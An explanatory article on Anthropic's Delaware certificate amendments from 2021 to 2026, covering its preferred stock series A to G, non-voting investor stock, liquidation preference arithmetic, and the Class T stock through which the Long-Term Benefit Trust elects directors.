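# Anthropic's charter amendments: preferred stock series A to G and the Trust's Class T stock

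## How a Delaware charter creates preferred stock

Anthropic, PBC, which develops the Claude AI models, is a Delaware company. Between 2021 and 2026 it repeatedly amended its certificate of incorporation, mostly to create preferred stock it was about to sell to investors, and in 2023 also to create the Class T stock that lets a trust elect some of its directors. People outside the company read the amendments because they were among the few public legal documents about its ownership until Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) in October 2026.

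### The charter and how it changes

Founders create a company by filing a certificate of incorporation, or charter, with the state. Delaware's *General Corporation Law* requires a company with more than one class of stock to state in its charter the total number of shares it may issue, the number in each class, and the rights of each class. A class can contain several series. Series A and Series B, for example, are normally series of preferred stock, each with its own price and terms.

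To amend a charter under section 242 of the Delaware Code, the board first adopts a resolution that sets out the change and declares it advisable, and the stockholders then vote. The amendment passes if holders of a majority of the outstanding voting stock approve it, along with a majority of any class that has a separate vote. Open Casebook's *DGCL Sec. 242*, a law-school text, emphasizes that stockholders can reject an amendment but cannot start one or pass one against the board's wishes. Whoever elects a majority of the board can therefore block every later change to the charter.

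Two further rules in section 242 matter for Anthropic. The first gives the holders of a class a separate vote on any amendment that would change the class's rights for the worse, even if their stock is otherwise non-voting. If the amendment would harm only one series of the class, the separate vote belongs to that series alone. A class also votes separately on a change in its number of authorized shares, unless the charter opts out. Under the second rule, if a charter requires a larger vote than the statute does, only that same larger vote can remove the requirement. Otherwise a bare majority could delete a 75% requirement and then act without it.

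A private company seldom needs to call a stockholder meeting to amend its charter. Unless the charter forbids it, section 228 of the Delaware Code lets stockholders with enough votes sign written consents instead, without advance notice to the rest. The signatures must reach the company within 60 days of the first one, and the company must promptly tell the holders who did not sign. A few large stockholders can therefore approve the amendment for a funding round in private, and outsiders may not learn of it until the company files the new certificate.

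The company usually files an "amended and restated" certificate. Section 245 allows it to merge the original charter and all later amendments into one document and to make new changes at the same time. If the restatement changes anything of substance, it needs the same votes as any other amendment. Once filed, it replaces everything before it except the original date of incorporation. The latest certificate is therefore the whole charter, but anyone who wants to know what changed has to compare two long certificates clause by clause.

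A new series normally requires a new filing because its terms have to go into the charter. A company can avoid the stockholder vote by using what lawyers call blank check preferred, where the charter authorizes some preferred shares without terms and lets the board set the terms later. Even then, section 151 of the Delaware Code requires the company to file a certificate of designations with the terms the board chose. Blank check preferred is rare in start-ups, because investors generally don't want the board to be able to rank new shares ahead of theirs without asking them. NVCA's *Amended and Restated Certificate of Incorporation*, the model charter of the National Venture Capital Association, leaves it out and describes it as unusual for a venture-backed company.

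### Authorized shares and issued shares

A charter sets the maximum number of shares the company may issue, called authorized shares. Issued shares are the ones it has actually given to stockholders. Directors can issue stock up to the authorized number without asking stockholders to approve another charter amendment, but they need an amendment to issue more.

Suppose a certificate authorizes 10 million shares of a new series with an original issue price of $10. This is the price per share written into the charter for that series, and it normally matches what the first buyers paid, with later adjustments for stock splits. A reader can multiply the two numbers to estimate that the company means to raise up to $100 million. The company may have sold less, but the estimate is usually decent for preferred stock because companies tend to authorize about as many shares as they expect to sell in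 the round.

The authorized number of common shares is a much worse guide to the number outstanding. NVCA advises companies to authorize enough common stock to cover the shares already outstanding, employee stock options, and the conversion of all preferred stock. Many of the shares authorized for options and conversion may never be issued. A charter alone therefore does not show what percentage of the company an investor bought or what valuation the investor accepted, because both calculations need the number of shares outstanding.

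A company records who holds its shares in its stock ledger, not in its charter, and it does not file the ledger with the state. Stockholders can demand to inspect the ledger for a proper purpose, and directors can inspect it too, but the public has no such right. A reader of Anthropic's certificates could therefore learn that a series existed, how large it could be and what it cost, but would still have to rely on press reports or company announcements for the buyers' names.

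### What preferred stock pays

Preferred stock is "preferred" mainly because of its liquidation preference, the amount its holders receive before common holders get anything if the company winds up or is sold. A sale counts because charters normally treat a merger or a sale of the company as a "deemed liquidation event".

The multiple sets how many times the original issue price preferred holders are owed before common stockholders are paid. At 1x, a holder who paid $10 a share has first claim to $10 a share. Seniority determines which series is paid first when there is too little money for everyone. Under the NVCA model, all series rank equally and share any shortfall in proportion to what the company owes them, but a later investor can negotiate to be paid first. Participation determines whether holders can collect both their preference and a share of what remains. Holders of participating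 stock can, while holders of non-participating stock choose between their preference and the payout on common stock.

That choice depends on conversion, the right preferred holders normally have to exchange their shares for common stock. The rate usually starts at one for one and is adjusted for splits and sometimes for later share sales at a lower price. An investor converts when the common stock is worth more than the preference. Under the NVCA charter, holders receive the greater of the two amounts without having to convert.

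Take an investor who pays $100 million for 10% of a company, with a 1x non-participating preference. Assume that the company has no debt and no other preferred stock. If a buyer later acquires it, the investor compares $100 million with 10% of the price:

| Sale price | Value of the preference | Value if converted | Investor receives | Common holders receive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $50 million | $50 million | $5 million | $50 million | nothing |
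| $300 million | $100 million | $30 million | $100 million | $200 million |
| $1 billion | $100 million | $100 million | $100 million | $900 million |
| $2 billion | $100 million | $200 million | $200 million | $1.8 billion |

The two choices are worth the same at a sale price of $1 billion, which is also the valuation at which the investor bought in ($100 million divided by 10%). Between $100 million and $1 billion, the investor gets the same amount, and every extra dollar goes to the founders and employees who hold common stock. These common stockholders therefore have a strong reason to hold out for a better offer in that range, while the investor has little. Above $1 billion, the preference no longer matters and the investor is in effect an ordinary 10% owner.

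Different terms would change these payouts. With participating stock, the same investor would receive the $100 million preference plus 10% of what remained, which comes to $120 million from the $300 million sale and $290 million from the $2 billion sale. With a 2x non-participating preference, the investor would receive $200 million from the $300 million sale and would gain by converting to common stock only if the company sold for more than $2 billion. Seniority matters when the sale price is too low to cover every preference. If a second investor held a $200 million preference and the company sold for $150 million, equal ranking would give the first investor $50 million and the second $100 million. If the second investor ranked ahead, the first would get nothing.

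With many series, the calculation becomes circular, as the NVCA model charter notes in a footnote. Whether one series should convert depends on how much is left for common stock, which depends on which other series convert. Holders who bought early at a low price will convert at sale prices where the latest buyers still prefer their money back. In a company whose share price has risen steeply, the preference therefore mostly protects the people who invested last.

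Preferred stock commonly votes "as converted", which means that each share has as many votes as the common shares it could convert into, and its holders vote alongside the common holders on most questions. The charter can set different terms, because Section 151 allows a company to create stock with full, limited or no voting powers. Two investors can therefore pay the same price for the same liquidation preference while only one of them gets voting rights. Anthropic sold both voting and non-voting preferred stock.

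### What public benefit status adds

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation (PBC), a for-profit company whose charter names a specific public benefit. The directors of a PBC must balance that benefit against the stockholders' financial interests and the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) compared the wording in Anthropic's certificates of incorporation. In 2021 the company was to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly "for the cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity", but later versions, up to 2024, changed the ending to "for the long term benefit of humanity".

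The duty to balance leaves directors considerable discretion. Under section 365 of the Delaware Code, directors satisfy it if their decision is informed and disinterested and is not one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". They owe members of the public no duty on account of the stated benefit. Only stockholders who together own at least 2% of the outstanding shares can sue to enforce the balance. In a listed company, shares worth $2 million are enough if that is less than 2%. The company must report on its public benefit to stockholders at least every two years, but it need not publish the report unless its charter or bylaws require it.

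Delaware's Court of Chancery first ruled on these duties on 29 July 2026, in Drakes Landing. A private PBC that needed money had taken it from two existing investors as convertible debt, which could raise their stake from about 25% to nearly 85%. Other stockholders sued the directors who had negotiated the deal, and the court dismissed the claims. *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations* (Simmerman, Greecher and colleagues, 2026) explains that directors who sell control of an ordinary Delaware company must seek the best value for stockholders, whereas the directors of a PBC must still balance all three interests. Simmerman, Greecher and their colleagues are lawyers at Wilson Sonsini, which is also named on the cover of Anthropic's registration statement, and they welcome the freedom this gives boards.

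A liquidation preference fixes how the money from a sale is divided, but it does not oblige a PBC's board to take the highest bid. The law lets directors put the public benefit ahead of profit in a given decision, though very little in it would force them to. Much therefore depends on who elects the directors, which is determined by the votes attached to each class of stock.

### How the certificates became public

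Delaware's Secretary of State sells copies of filed certificates on request. Zach Stein-Perlman, who ran AI Lab Watch, a site that followed the safety practices of AI companies, requested Anthropic's in June 2024. He reported in *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* (2024) that he received the current certificate and the past versions, and he later shared them in an online folder. He wanted to know how easily stockholders could overrule the Long-Term Benefit Trust, the body that holds the Class T stock. Anthropic had written publicly that "sufficiently large supermajorities" of stockholders could change the Trust without its trustees' consent, but had not given the percentages, which were in the certificate.

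Drake Thomas, a contributor to the online forum LessWrong, later paid the state $60 for the March 2025 version, scanned it and posted it. Under the Delaware Code, an uncertified copy costs $10 for the first page and $2 for each further page, so $60 covers 26 pages. Neither man claimed expertise in corporate law. Stein-Perlman warned that he would probably miss a well-hidden loophole and asked for someone with the right training to read the document too. Their copies are good evidence of what Anthropic filed, but their readings of the harder clauses deserve more caution.

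The certificates also referred to contracts that Anthropic did not have to file with Delaware, and that stayed private at the time:

- The Trust Agreement is the contract that governs the Trust. An agreement of this kind normally covers how trustees take and leave office, what they may do, and who can go to court if they break the rules. Stein-Perlman expected most of the stockholders' real power over the Trust to come from this document. He worried in particular about a clause that let the company and some long-standing stockholders "enforce" the Trust. In a later comment under *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, he reported hearing that such clauses are normal in Delaware and matter only if the Trust breaks its rules, though he had not confirmed this.
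- The Voting Agreement is a contract among stockholders about how they will use their votes. Such agreements usually commit the parties to elect certain people to the board, and often to support a sale that a set majority has approved. Anthropic's also contained the definition of "Founders", a group whose shares counted separately in votes on changing the Class T provisions. Without it, a reader of the charter could see the percentage of founders' stock required but not whose stock that was.
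- The Investors' Rights Agreement normally gives larger investors regular financial information, the chance to buy into later rounds, and help with selling their shares once the company is public. It can also list decisions that the board may not take by a simple majority. By March 2025 Anthropic's charter referred to a list of this kind, without reproducing it.

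## The preferred stock created from 2021 to February 2026

### The change in the public benefit

Anthropic replaced the public benefit wording of its 2021 certificate early on with "for the long term benefit of humanity". Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (October 2023) quotes the new wording, and Anthropic still used it in its registration statement three years later.

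The new phrase refers to a time horizon instead of the kinds of improvement listed in the old one, "cultural, social and technological improvement". That arguably makes it easier for directors to defend a decision that costs money now but benefits people decades from now. The practical effect is probably small, because the directors already had wide discretion. Both versions also commit the company to "develop and maintain advanced AI", so a stockholder would have little basis under either one to argue that the company should stop doing so.

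### The series and their terms

By February 2026, Anthropic had sold seven lettered series of preferred stock, most with sub-series such as D-1 and D-2. *Anthropic stock*, a page on Forge, a marketplace for private company shares, lists the series and sub-series. Forge estimates its valuations from companies' certificates but does not verify the information it receives, so its figures need to be checked against the charter.

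Forge lists the same basic terms for every series. Each has a 1x non-participating preference, ranks equally with the others and converts into common stock one for one. Each also carries a 6% non-cumulative dividend, so if the board skips a dividend, the company does not owe it later.

| Series | Funding date | Shares (millions) | Original issue price | Amount | Valuation | General vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
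| A | 28 May 2021 | 48.6 | $2.57 | $125 million | $623 million | yes |
| B | 3 Feb 2023 | 87.4 | $11.23 | $982 million | $4.02 billion | not found for the whole series |
| C-1 | 23 May 2023 | 26.4 | $11.23 | $296 million | $4.55 billion | not found |
| C-2 | 23 May 2023 | 13.4 | $11.23 | $150 million | $4.55 billion | not found |
| D-1 | 27 Oct 2023 | 35.0 | $30.00 | $1.05 billion | $14.55 billion | not found |
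| D-2 | 27 Mar 2024 | 4.4 | $27.00 | $120 million | $18.4 billion | not found |
| D-3 | 27 Mar 2024 | 5.0 | $30.00 | $150 million | $18.4 billion | not found |
| E-1 | 3 Mar 2025 | 51.5 | $56.09 | $2.89 billion | $61.5 billion | not found |
| E-2 | 3 Mar 2025 | 77.1 | $20.93 | $1.61 billion | $61.5 billion | not found |
| E-3 | 22 Nov 2024 | 12.7 | $56.09 | $710 million | $41.07 billion | no, if Amazon's |
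| E-4 | 22 Nov 2024 | 15.3 | $50.48 | $774 million | $41.07 billion | no, if Amazon's |
| E-5 | 22 Nov 2024 | 24.2 | $53.28 | $1.29 billion | $41.07 billion | no, if Amazon's |
| F-1 | 2 Sep 2025 | 89.2 | $140.97 | $12.58 billion | $183 billion | not found |
| F-2 | 2 Sep 2025 | 20.1 | $20.93 | $420 million | $183 billion | not found |
| G-1 | 12 Feb 2026 | 58.5 | $259.14 | $15.16 billion | $380 billion | not found |
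| G-2 | 12 Feb 2026 | 54.3 | $259.14 | $14.06 billion | $380 billion | not found |
| G-3 | 12 Feb 2026 | 13.3 | $20.93 | $278 million | $380 billion | not found |
| G-4 | 12 Feb 2026 | 2.1 | $233.22 | $501 million | $380 billion | not found |

Forge labels the share counts "outstanding", but if it took them from the certificates, they are authorized shares. The difference seems to be small, because the totals match the announced round sizes. Anthropic (2025) announced Series F as a $13 billion round, and F-1 and F-2 add up to $13.0 billion. GIC (2026), which led Series G with Coatue, put that round at $30 billion, and the four G sub-series add up to the same amount.

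The rounds differed mainly in price. A Series G-1 share cost about 100 times as much as a Series A share, while the valuation rose about 610 times. The valuation rose more because of dilution. Dividing each valuation by the share price gives roughly 240 million shares in 2021 and 1.47 billion in February 2026. The price did not rise between Series B and Series C, whose buyers both paid $11.23 a share.

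Some of these funding dates cannot be when the investors put their money in. Forge dates Series B to February 2023 and lists Sam Bankman-Fried, founder of the crypto exchange FTX, as an investor. But FTX went bankrupt in November 2022, and The Block's *FTX seeks permission to speedily sell 8% stake in Anthropic* dates his investment to October 2021. The February date may be the date of a later filing or of the last sale in the series. Forge also lists FTX's venture arm as an investor in Series C, which Anthropic sold six months after the bankruptcy, so Forge's investor lists are weak evidence of who bought what.

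Series E has a similar problem. Forge dates E-3, E-4 and E-5 to November 2024, but their prices are 100%, 90% and 95% of the E-1 price, which was set in the March 2025 round. Anthropic could hardly have fixed those prices four months earlier. It more likely added all five sub-series to the charter at about the same time, and Forge gave three of them the date of Amazon's original investment.

Anthropic did not amend its charter exactly once for each series letter. One of the public certificates is dated 21 September 2023, four months after Series C and a month before Forge's date for D-1. Series D also spans several months.

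### Why one round has several prices

Buyers of Series G-3 paid $20.93 per share in a round where most investors paid $259.14. They probably held convertible notes, which are loans that the lender can exchange for stock later, usually when the company next sells shares. The contract may set the exchange price at a discount to what the new investors pay, or fix it in advance. If the company's value rises quickly, a lender with a fixed price gets far more stock for the same money than new investors do.

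The prices in the table fit both kinds of deal. D-2, E-4 and G-4 each cost 10% less than the main shares in their round, and E-5 cost 5% less. The $20.93 price looks fixed in advance, because it recurs in Series E, F and G while the main price rises from $56.09 to $259.14. The contracts would show how each price was set, but *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reported that Anthropic blacked out several conversion prices in the versions it gave the SEC.

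Anthropic needed separate sub-series for these shares because the liquidation preference is calculated from the original issue price. If it had given noteholders ordinary G-1 shares, someone who had lent $20.93 per share would have had first claim to $259.14 per share in a sale, more than 12 times the amount lent. With a separate sub-series, the noteholder still gets a cheap share but has a preference only for the amount paid for it.

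The headline size of a round therefore overstates the new cash in it. The difference is small in Series G, where about $780 million of the $30 billion appears to be converted notes, and in Series F, where $420 million of the $13 billion does. It was much larger in Series E. By Forge's figures, E-1 accounts for $2.89 billion of the series' $7.3 billion, and most of the rest looks like converted notes.

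### Non-voting preferred stock

Anthropic's charter treated some of its preferred stock as "Non-Voting Preferred Stock". The holders had the usual financial rights but no general vote. Under the passages AI Lab Watch quoted, their shares are excluded when counting whether a proposal has enough support. The holders kept the separate class or series vote that Delaware law gives to anyone whose rights an amendment would harm.

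Excluding non-voting shares from the count gives each remaining share more weight. Suppose a company has 200 preferred shares, 100 of them non-voting, and a change needs the approval of 75% of the voting preferred. Holders of 75 shares, only 37.5% of the preferred stock, can pass it, and holders of 26 shares can block it. Anthropic could therefore raise billions of dollars from an investor without giving that investor any weight in these votes, but this also left the votes to a smaller group of shareholders.

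Series A could vote. The charter excludes it when counting the "Preferred Stock entitled to vote generally," which would be unnecessary if Series A had no votes. Some Series C shares could vote and others could not, which probably explains why the charter had both a C-1 and a C-2 with the same price and preference. Anthropic may have split G-1 and G-2, a similar pair, for the same reason, though the price doesn't show which of the two could vote.

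#### FTX

FTX's bankruptcy managers disclosed in early 2024 that FTX owned 7.84% of Anthropic, according to The Block, when they asked a court for permission to sell its shares. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has said that he gave Bankman-Fried non-voting shares and kept him off the board. FTX's Series B shares were therefore almost certainly non-voting. Forge lists Series B on a single line, so its data don't show whether the other investors in that series had the same terms.

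The distinction between voting and nonvoting shares mattered once FTX failed. Its managers were selling assets to repay creditors, and for a time they controlled nearly 8% of Anthropic, though they had no particular reason to care about its future. If those shares had carried votes, the managers would also have had a say in choosing a director and approving charter amendments.

#### Amazon and Google

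Amazon and Google sell Anthropic computing power and have financed it heavily, partly through convertible notes. Neither holds voting shares. Amazon describes its stock as "nonvoting preferred stock" in a quarterly report quoted in AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*.

Until a note converts into stock, its holder has no shares and no vote, and the investment does not appear in the charter's list of series. Notice.co's *Anthropic Report* (2024) counts $11 billion raised by December 2024, including $4 billion that November with no price per share, while Forge's entries dated up to then total only about $5.6 billion. Much of the difference is probably money that Anthropic had received or been promised as notes that had not yet converted. Adding up the series in the charter at the end of 2024 would have badly underestimated how much Amazon and Google had at stake.

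When a note converts, the company issues preferred shares at the price set in the contract. Amazon's converted shares appear to include series E-3, E-4 and E-5, since Forge lists Amazon as their only investor. These roughly 52 million shares cost $2.8 billion and would have been worth $13.5 billion at the Series G price. Forge lists Google's parent company, Alphabet, as an investor in D-1, but does not identify who received the $20.93 shares in E-2, F-2 and G-3. Those shares cost $2.3 billion and would have been worth about $28.6 billion at the Series G price. Amazon and Google are the obvious candidates, though how the shares would be split between them is unclear.

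These gains affect both sides' accounts. Amazon raised the value of its non-voting preferred stock by about $50.5 billion in the second quarter of 2026 alone, citing the prices in Anthropic's fundraising. Anthropic reported a loss, because a company that owes stock at a fixed low price owes more as the stock becomes more valuable, and accounting rules can require it to record the increase as a loss. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, attributes Anthropic's loss of about $80 billion in the first half of 2026 to this revaluation and points out that the notes had in effect already converted. The loss is therefore weak evidence of whether the business was spending more than it earned.

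Investors with non-voting stock can still have some influence. Amazon and Google supply chips and data centers that Anthropic would struggle to replace, and the financing agreements Rijo describes tie some of their money to milestones. Rijo also reported that Amazon had accepted a 12% cap on its stake. Anthropic kept the same separation for its common stock in the 2026 registration statement, which described the holders of its non-voting Class N shares as "primarily strategic business partners".

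### The Electing Preferred Director

The preferred holders' main power over the board was electing one director. By 2024 the charter provided for five directors once the Trust's powers had fully phased in. The Trust would elect three through its Class T stock, the holders of voting common stock would elect one, and the "Electing Preferred Holders" would elect the fifth, called the Electing Preferred Director. AI Lab Watch could not tell from the certificate who held the voting common stock or who the Electing Preferred Holders were. Non-voting preferred stock carried no vote for the preferred seat, so Amazon and Google had no part in filling it.

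Between its 2023 and March 2025 versions, the charter gained a clause that gave more power to the Electing Preferred Director, who, as one of five directors, could not normally block a decision alone. For decisions listed in the Investors' Rights Agreement, the board might need the approval of either this director or at least 61% of the directors then in office.

Three directors out of five is 60%, just short of the 61% threshold. The three directors elected by the Trust would be a majority, but to approve the listed decisions they would need one more vote, from either the Electing Preferred Director or the director elected by the common stockholders. The Electing Preferred Director could not block these decisions alone, because the other four directors could approve them.

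How much this clause limited the Trust depends on the list. If the list covered only matters such as issuing stock that ranks ahead of existing investors' shares, the clause would be ordinary investor protection. If it included dismissing the chief executive, the Trust's directors would lack the power a board majority most needs in a crisis. The clause applied only while the Electing Preferred Holders were entitled to a seat.

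Stockholders could change the Class T provisions in two ways. In one of them, Series A voted separately, although it had raised only a small part of the money, and the other voting preferred stock voted together. An investor who put in a few million dollars in 2021 could therefore have more influence over the Trust's future than one who put in billions later.

### What the Series G preference was worth

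Series G investors paid $30 billion for about 7.9% of the company, at a valuation of $380 billion. For those who paid $259.14 a share, the preference would matter only in a sale below about $380 billion. Later share issues would raise that threshold somewhat, because the sale price would be divided among more shares.

Below that point, the preference moves money from common holders and early investors to more recent investors. By Forge's figures, the preferences on all series up to G totaled about $53 billion, so common stockholders would have received nothing in a sale for less than that. The table shows the payout per share at higher and lower sale prices. It uses the 1.47 billion shares implied by the Series G valuation and assumes that all preferred series rank equally and that there is no debt and no unconverted notes.

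| Sale price | Each G-1 share | Each common share | Each share if there were no preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 billion | $244 | $0 | $34 |
| $100 billion | $259 | $45 | $68 |
| $200 billion | $259 | $125 | $136 |
| $380 billion | $259 | $259 | $259 |

In a sale at $100 billion, holders of G-1 and G-2 would own under 8% of the shares and receive 29% of the proceeds. This protection is valuable, but it applies only if Anthropic loses a large part of its value and someone then buys it. In a sale at $200 billion, close to half the Series G valuation, common holders would receive only about 8% less than they otherwise would.

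Noteholders in the same round would benefit from converting at lower sale prices. A G-4 holder, who paid 10% less, would do better by converting in any sale above about $345 billion. A G-3 holder, with a preference of only $20.93 a share, would convert in any sale above about $73 billion. In a $100 billion sale, G-1 investors would just get their money back, while G-3 investors would more than double theirs.

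## The Class T stock created for the Trust in 2023

Anthropic created Class T stock in May 2023, when it closed its Series C round, and gave all of it to the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Class T has almost no financial value, unlike the preferred stock, which investors had bought mainly for a claim to money. Its main use is to elect and remove some of Anthropic's directors.

### Why Anthropic wanted a different kind of stockholder

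Two years before the Class T stock was created, Anthropic's 2021 Series A investment documents provided for a "Long-Term Benefit Committee", which was not due to elect a director until 2023. In September 2023, Anthropic said it had used the time in between to look for weaknesses in the legal structure and to choose people for it, a process that led to the Trust.

Anthropic argues that AI could bring costs and benefits to people who have no contract with the company and so can't bargain over them. Public benefit status lets directors take those people into account. But only stockholders can elect, remove or sue directors, so a director who puts the public first still answers to investors. Anthropic therefore created Class T stock to make the Trust a stockholder with no money at stake.

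Anthropic expected the Trust to stay out of ordinary commercial decisions and to matter in extreme cases. For example, the Trust could make sure that executives had reason to check a model carefully for catastrophic risks, even if a rival might reach the market first. Brian Israel, Anthropic's general counsel, told TIME in 2024 that the company did not want to be "railroaded" into launching a model it was not sure was safe.

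### What Class T gives the Trust

The 2023 charter let the Trust elect one of five directors at first, then two, then three. These directors owe the same duties as the rest of the board, so they do not have to follow the Trust's instructions, but the Trust can remove them.

These rights belong to the class as a whole, so the number of shares hardly matters. John Morley, David Berger and Amy Simmerman, Anthropic's outside lawyers on the project, described the shares' financial claim as very small in the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance in 2023. By October 2026 Anthropic was telling prospective investors that Class T had no economic rights and no vote on matters put to stockholders generally.

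When Anthropic created Class T, it also added a board seat for the investors in Series C and later rounds. These investors are probably the "Electing Preferred Holders" whom AI Lab Watch could not identify from the certificate. Yasmin Razavi of Spark Capital, a venture capital firm, has held the preferred stockholders' seat.

The Trust also has a right to advance notice of some major actions. From July 2024, Anthropic had to give it five calendar days' notice before a sale or transfer of stock carrying at least half of the voting power. In *Anthropic's corporate structure*, the pseudonymous LessWrong contributor loops (2026) reports that the certificate also requires notice before Anthropic transfers a sufficiently capable AI model.

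Anthropic called these rights "protective provisions". In venture capital, that term usually means investors can veto an action, but the Trust only gets a warning. The Trust would have to work through its directors to stop a transfer, and five days is very little time to find a new director. Stein-Perlman, who obtained the certificates from Delaware, wrote on AI Lab Watch that he would have preferred a trigger of 2% of the votes instead of 50%, though he did not know how much trouble that would cause the company. A 2% trigger would probably apply to many routine deals, but the 50% trigger doesn't cover a buyer who builds a large minority stake.

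### The planned seats and the directors elected

Under the charter, the Trust would get its third seat on 24 May 2027 or eight months after the board determined that Anthropic had raised $6 billion, whichever came first. Fundraising brought the date forward to November 2024, so the board must have made its determination around March of that year. The charter allowed the Trust to fill its seats much earlier than it did.

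| Date | Seats open to the Trust | Directors it had elected who were in office |
|---|---|---|
| Autumn 2023 | 1 of 5 (planned) | none |
| May 2024 | 1 of 5 | Jay Kreps |
| July 2024 | 2 of 5 | Kreps |
| November 2024 | 3 of 5 | Kreps |
| May 2025 | 3 of 5 | Kreps, Reed Hastings |
| April 2026 | 4 of 7 | Kreps, Hastings, Vas Narasimhan, probably Chris Liddell |
| After 22 May 2026 | 4 of 7 | Hastings, Narasimhan, probably Liddell |

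At the end of May 2024, about eight months after the planned date, Anthropic announced the first of these directors, Kreps, the chief executive of the software company Confluent. It also announced that Luke Muehlhauser was leaving the board, which therefore stayed at four people. A year later, Anthropic announced that the Trust had chosen Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix.

For the six months before Hastings joined the board, the Trust had the right to elect a majority of the directors but had elected only one of the four. Nothing in the published parts of the charter suggests it needed anyone's permission to fill the other seats. The Trust seems to have either chosen to wait or been slow to act, though talks with the company may have played a part.

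In April 2026 Anthropic announced that the Trust had appointed Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, to the board, and that directors appointed by the Trust were now a majority. The charter had first allowed such a majority 17 months earlier. In 2023 Anthropic had publicly promised one within four years, so it met that promise about a year early.

A majority of the seven-member board is four directors, but announcements had named the Trust as the appointing body for only three. When Anthropic announced in February 2026 that Liddell, a former White House official, was joining the board, it did not make clear who had elected him. In the comments under Stein-Perlman (2024), *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, Stein-Perlman suggested that the Trust's fourth director was Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, rather than Liddell. He believed that her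 seat had passed from the common stockholders to the Trust in November 2024 and that the Trust had left her in it.

loops counts Liddell, because the September 2026 certificate gives the common stockholders two seats, which Dario and Daniela Amodei fill. The voting preferred holders have one seat and the Trust has four. Liddell is the better guess for that board, but Stein-Perlman may still be right about the earlier one. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026) also gives the Trust four of the seven seats.

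Directors elected by the Trust held a majority of the board for about five weeks. Kreps resigned on 22 May 2026, and the Trust had not replaced him by early October. That left three directors elected by the Trust and three elected by other stockholders. The charter gives the chief executive a second vote to break a tie if he sits on the board and has no conflict of interest, so Dario Amodei could decide most three-three splits. He could not use the second vote on a motion to dismiss him, but a tied motion would fail anyway. The Trust could restore its majority by filling the vacant seat.

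### The Transfer Approval Threshold

Stockholders could take these powers away only by a vote that met the charter's Transfer Approval Threshold. They could meet it either in a vote that counted three groups of stockholders separately or in one that counted all eligible votes together. Both ways became harder in November 2025, a year after the Trust gained its third seat.

- Until then, the separate count required a majority of the founders' voting common stock, a majority of Series A, and a majority of the other voting preferred stock. The joint count required 75% of all votes.
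- Afterwards, the separate count required 75% of the founders' stock, 50% of Series A and 75% of the other voting preferred. The joint count required 85%.

Neither count included non-voting preferred stock, and the joint count also excluded any votes attached to Class T. The Series A requirement fell slightly, from a majority to at least half.

The certificates do not show how many votes each group had, so the following split is hypothetical. Suppose there are 100 million votes:

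| Group | Votes (millions) | Needed before November 2025 | Needed afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founders' common stock | 20 | just over 10 | 15 |
| Other common stock | 25 | none | none |
| Series A | 5 | just over 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Other voting preferred | 50 | just over 25 | 37.5 |
| **Total if the groups vote separately** | 100 | just over 37.5 | 55 |
| **Total if all votes count together** | 100 | 75 | 85 |

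The separate count is much easier to meet if certain stockholders agree. In this example, holders of 38% of the votes could have changed the Class T provisions before November 2025, and holders of 55% could do so afterwards. The other common stockholders, who might include many employees, would have no say.

The joint count matters if one group refuses. Without the founders, everyone else in the example has 80 million votes, which would have met the old 75% requirement but falls short of 85%. After November 2025, the founders could therefore block both routes if they stayed united, as could holders of slightly more than 15 million of the other preferred votes. Series A holders could block the separate count with just over half of their 5 million votes, but could not block the joint count by themselves.

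If the founders instead held only 10 million votes and other common stockholders held 35 million, stockholders other than the founders could reach 85% on their own. Stein-Perlman later tried to work out the real holdings from public information but gave up, partly because some Series C shares could vote and others could not. He still tentatively concluded that the threshold was reasonable.

### The board's veto

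A change to the Class T provisions also needed the approval of at least 75% of the board. That meant four directors had to agree if five were in office, five if there were six, and six if there were seven. In each case, two directors could block the change.

Two loyal directors, less than a majority of the board, were enough to protect the Trust. The charter let the Trust elect two from July 2024, but it did not have two until Hastings joined in May 2025. Before that, Kreps was one of four directors. If the rule counted only directors in office, the other three made up exactly 75% and could have approved a change without her. If it counted all five seats, including the empty one, all four directors would have had to agree, and Kreps could have blocked a change alone.

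Once the Trust's directors are a majority of the board, they can block any charter amendment, because Delaware law requires the board to propose it. The 75% rule matters most when they are not a majority, for instance because the Trust has been slow to fill a seat.

### Could stockholders disempower the Trust?

Stein-Perlman raised this question in May 2024, before he had seen the certificates. He argued on AI Lab Watch that the public evidence was consistent with a Trust that would lose its powers if it did anything stockholders disliked. Anthropic had not yet disclosed how large a supermajority could overrule the trustees, and he feared that a few big investors, perhaps Amazon and Google, could reach it. Even without a vote, trustees who knew that stockholders could overrule them might avoid a confrontation.

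He also argued that publishing a few percentages would be easy for Anthropic, so its silence suggested that they would look bad. He asked the company to publish the Trust Agreement, or at least to let an outside auditor read it and report on it. He did not argue that the Trust should have as much power as possible, and he accepted that somebody might need to step in if it failed.

Israel told TIME that Amazon's and Google's non-voting stock would not count toward the supermajority. He added that Series B had no votes either, which suggests that the other buyers in that round had the same terms as FTX. This largely resolved the concern about Amazon and Google, at least for formal votes, but outsiders still did not know who the voting investors were.

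The certificates then gave the percentages, which were not obviously bad. Stein-Perlman called the thresholds that applied until November 2025 "pretty low" and could not judge the later ones without knowing who held the stock. He found no major problem elsewhere in the document, which he considered mildly good news. He was looking for a loophole, so his not finding one is somewhat reassuring, though he is not a lawyer.

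Stein-Perlman found two parts of the charter that seemed to conflict. Article IV, which creates Class T, appeared to keep the stock in existence until the Trust chose to convert it, and to forbid Anthropic from disempowering the holder before then. But Article IX sets out the votes needed to change the Class T provisions. If this reading of Article IV was right, stockholders could never use Article IX to weaken the Trust against its will. Stein-Perlman called his reading "crazy" and suspected that he had misunderstood the first clause.

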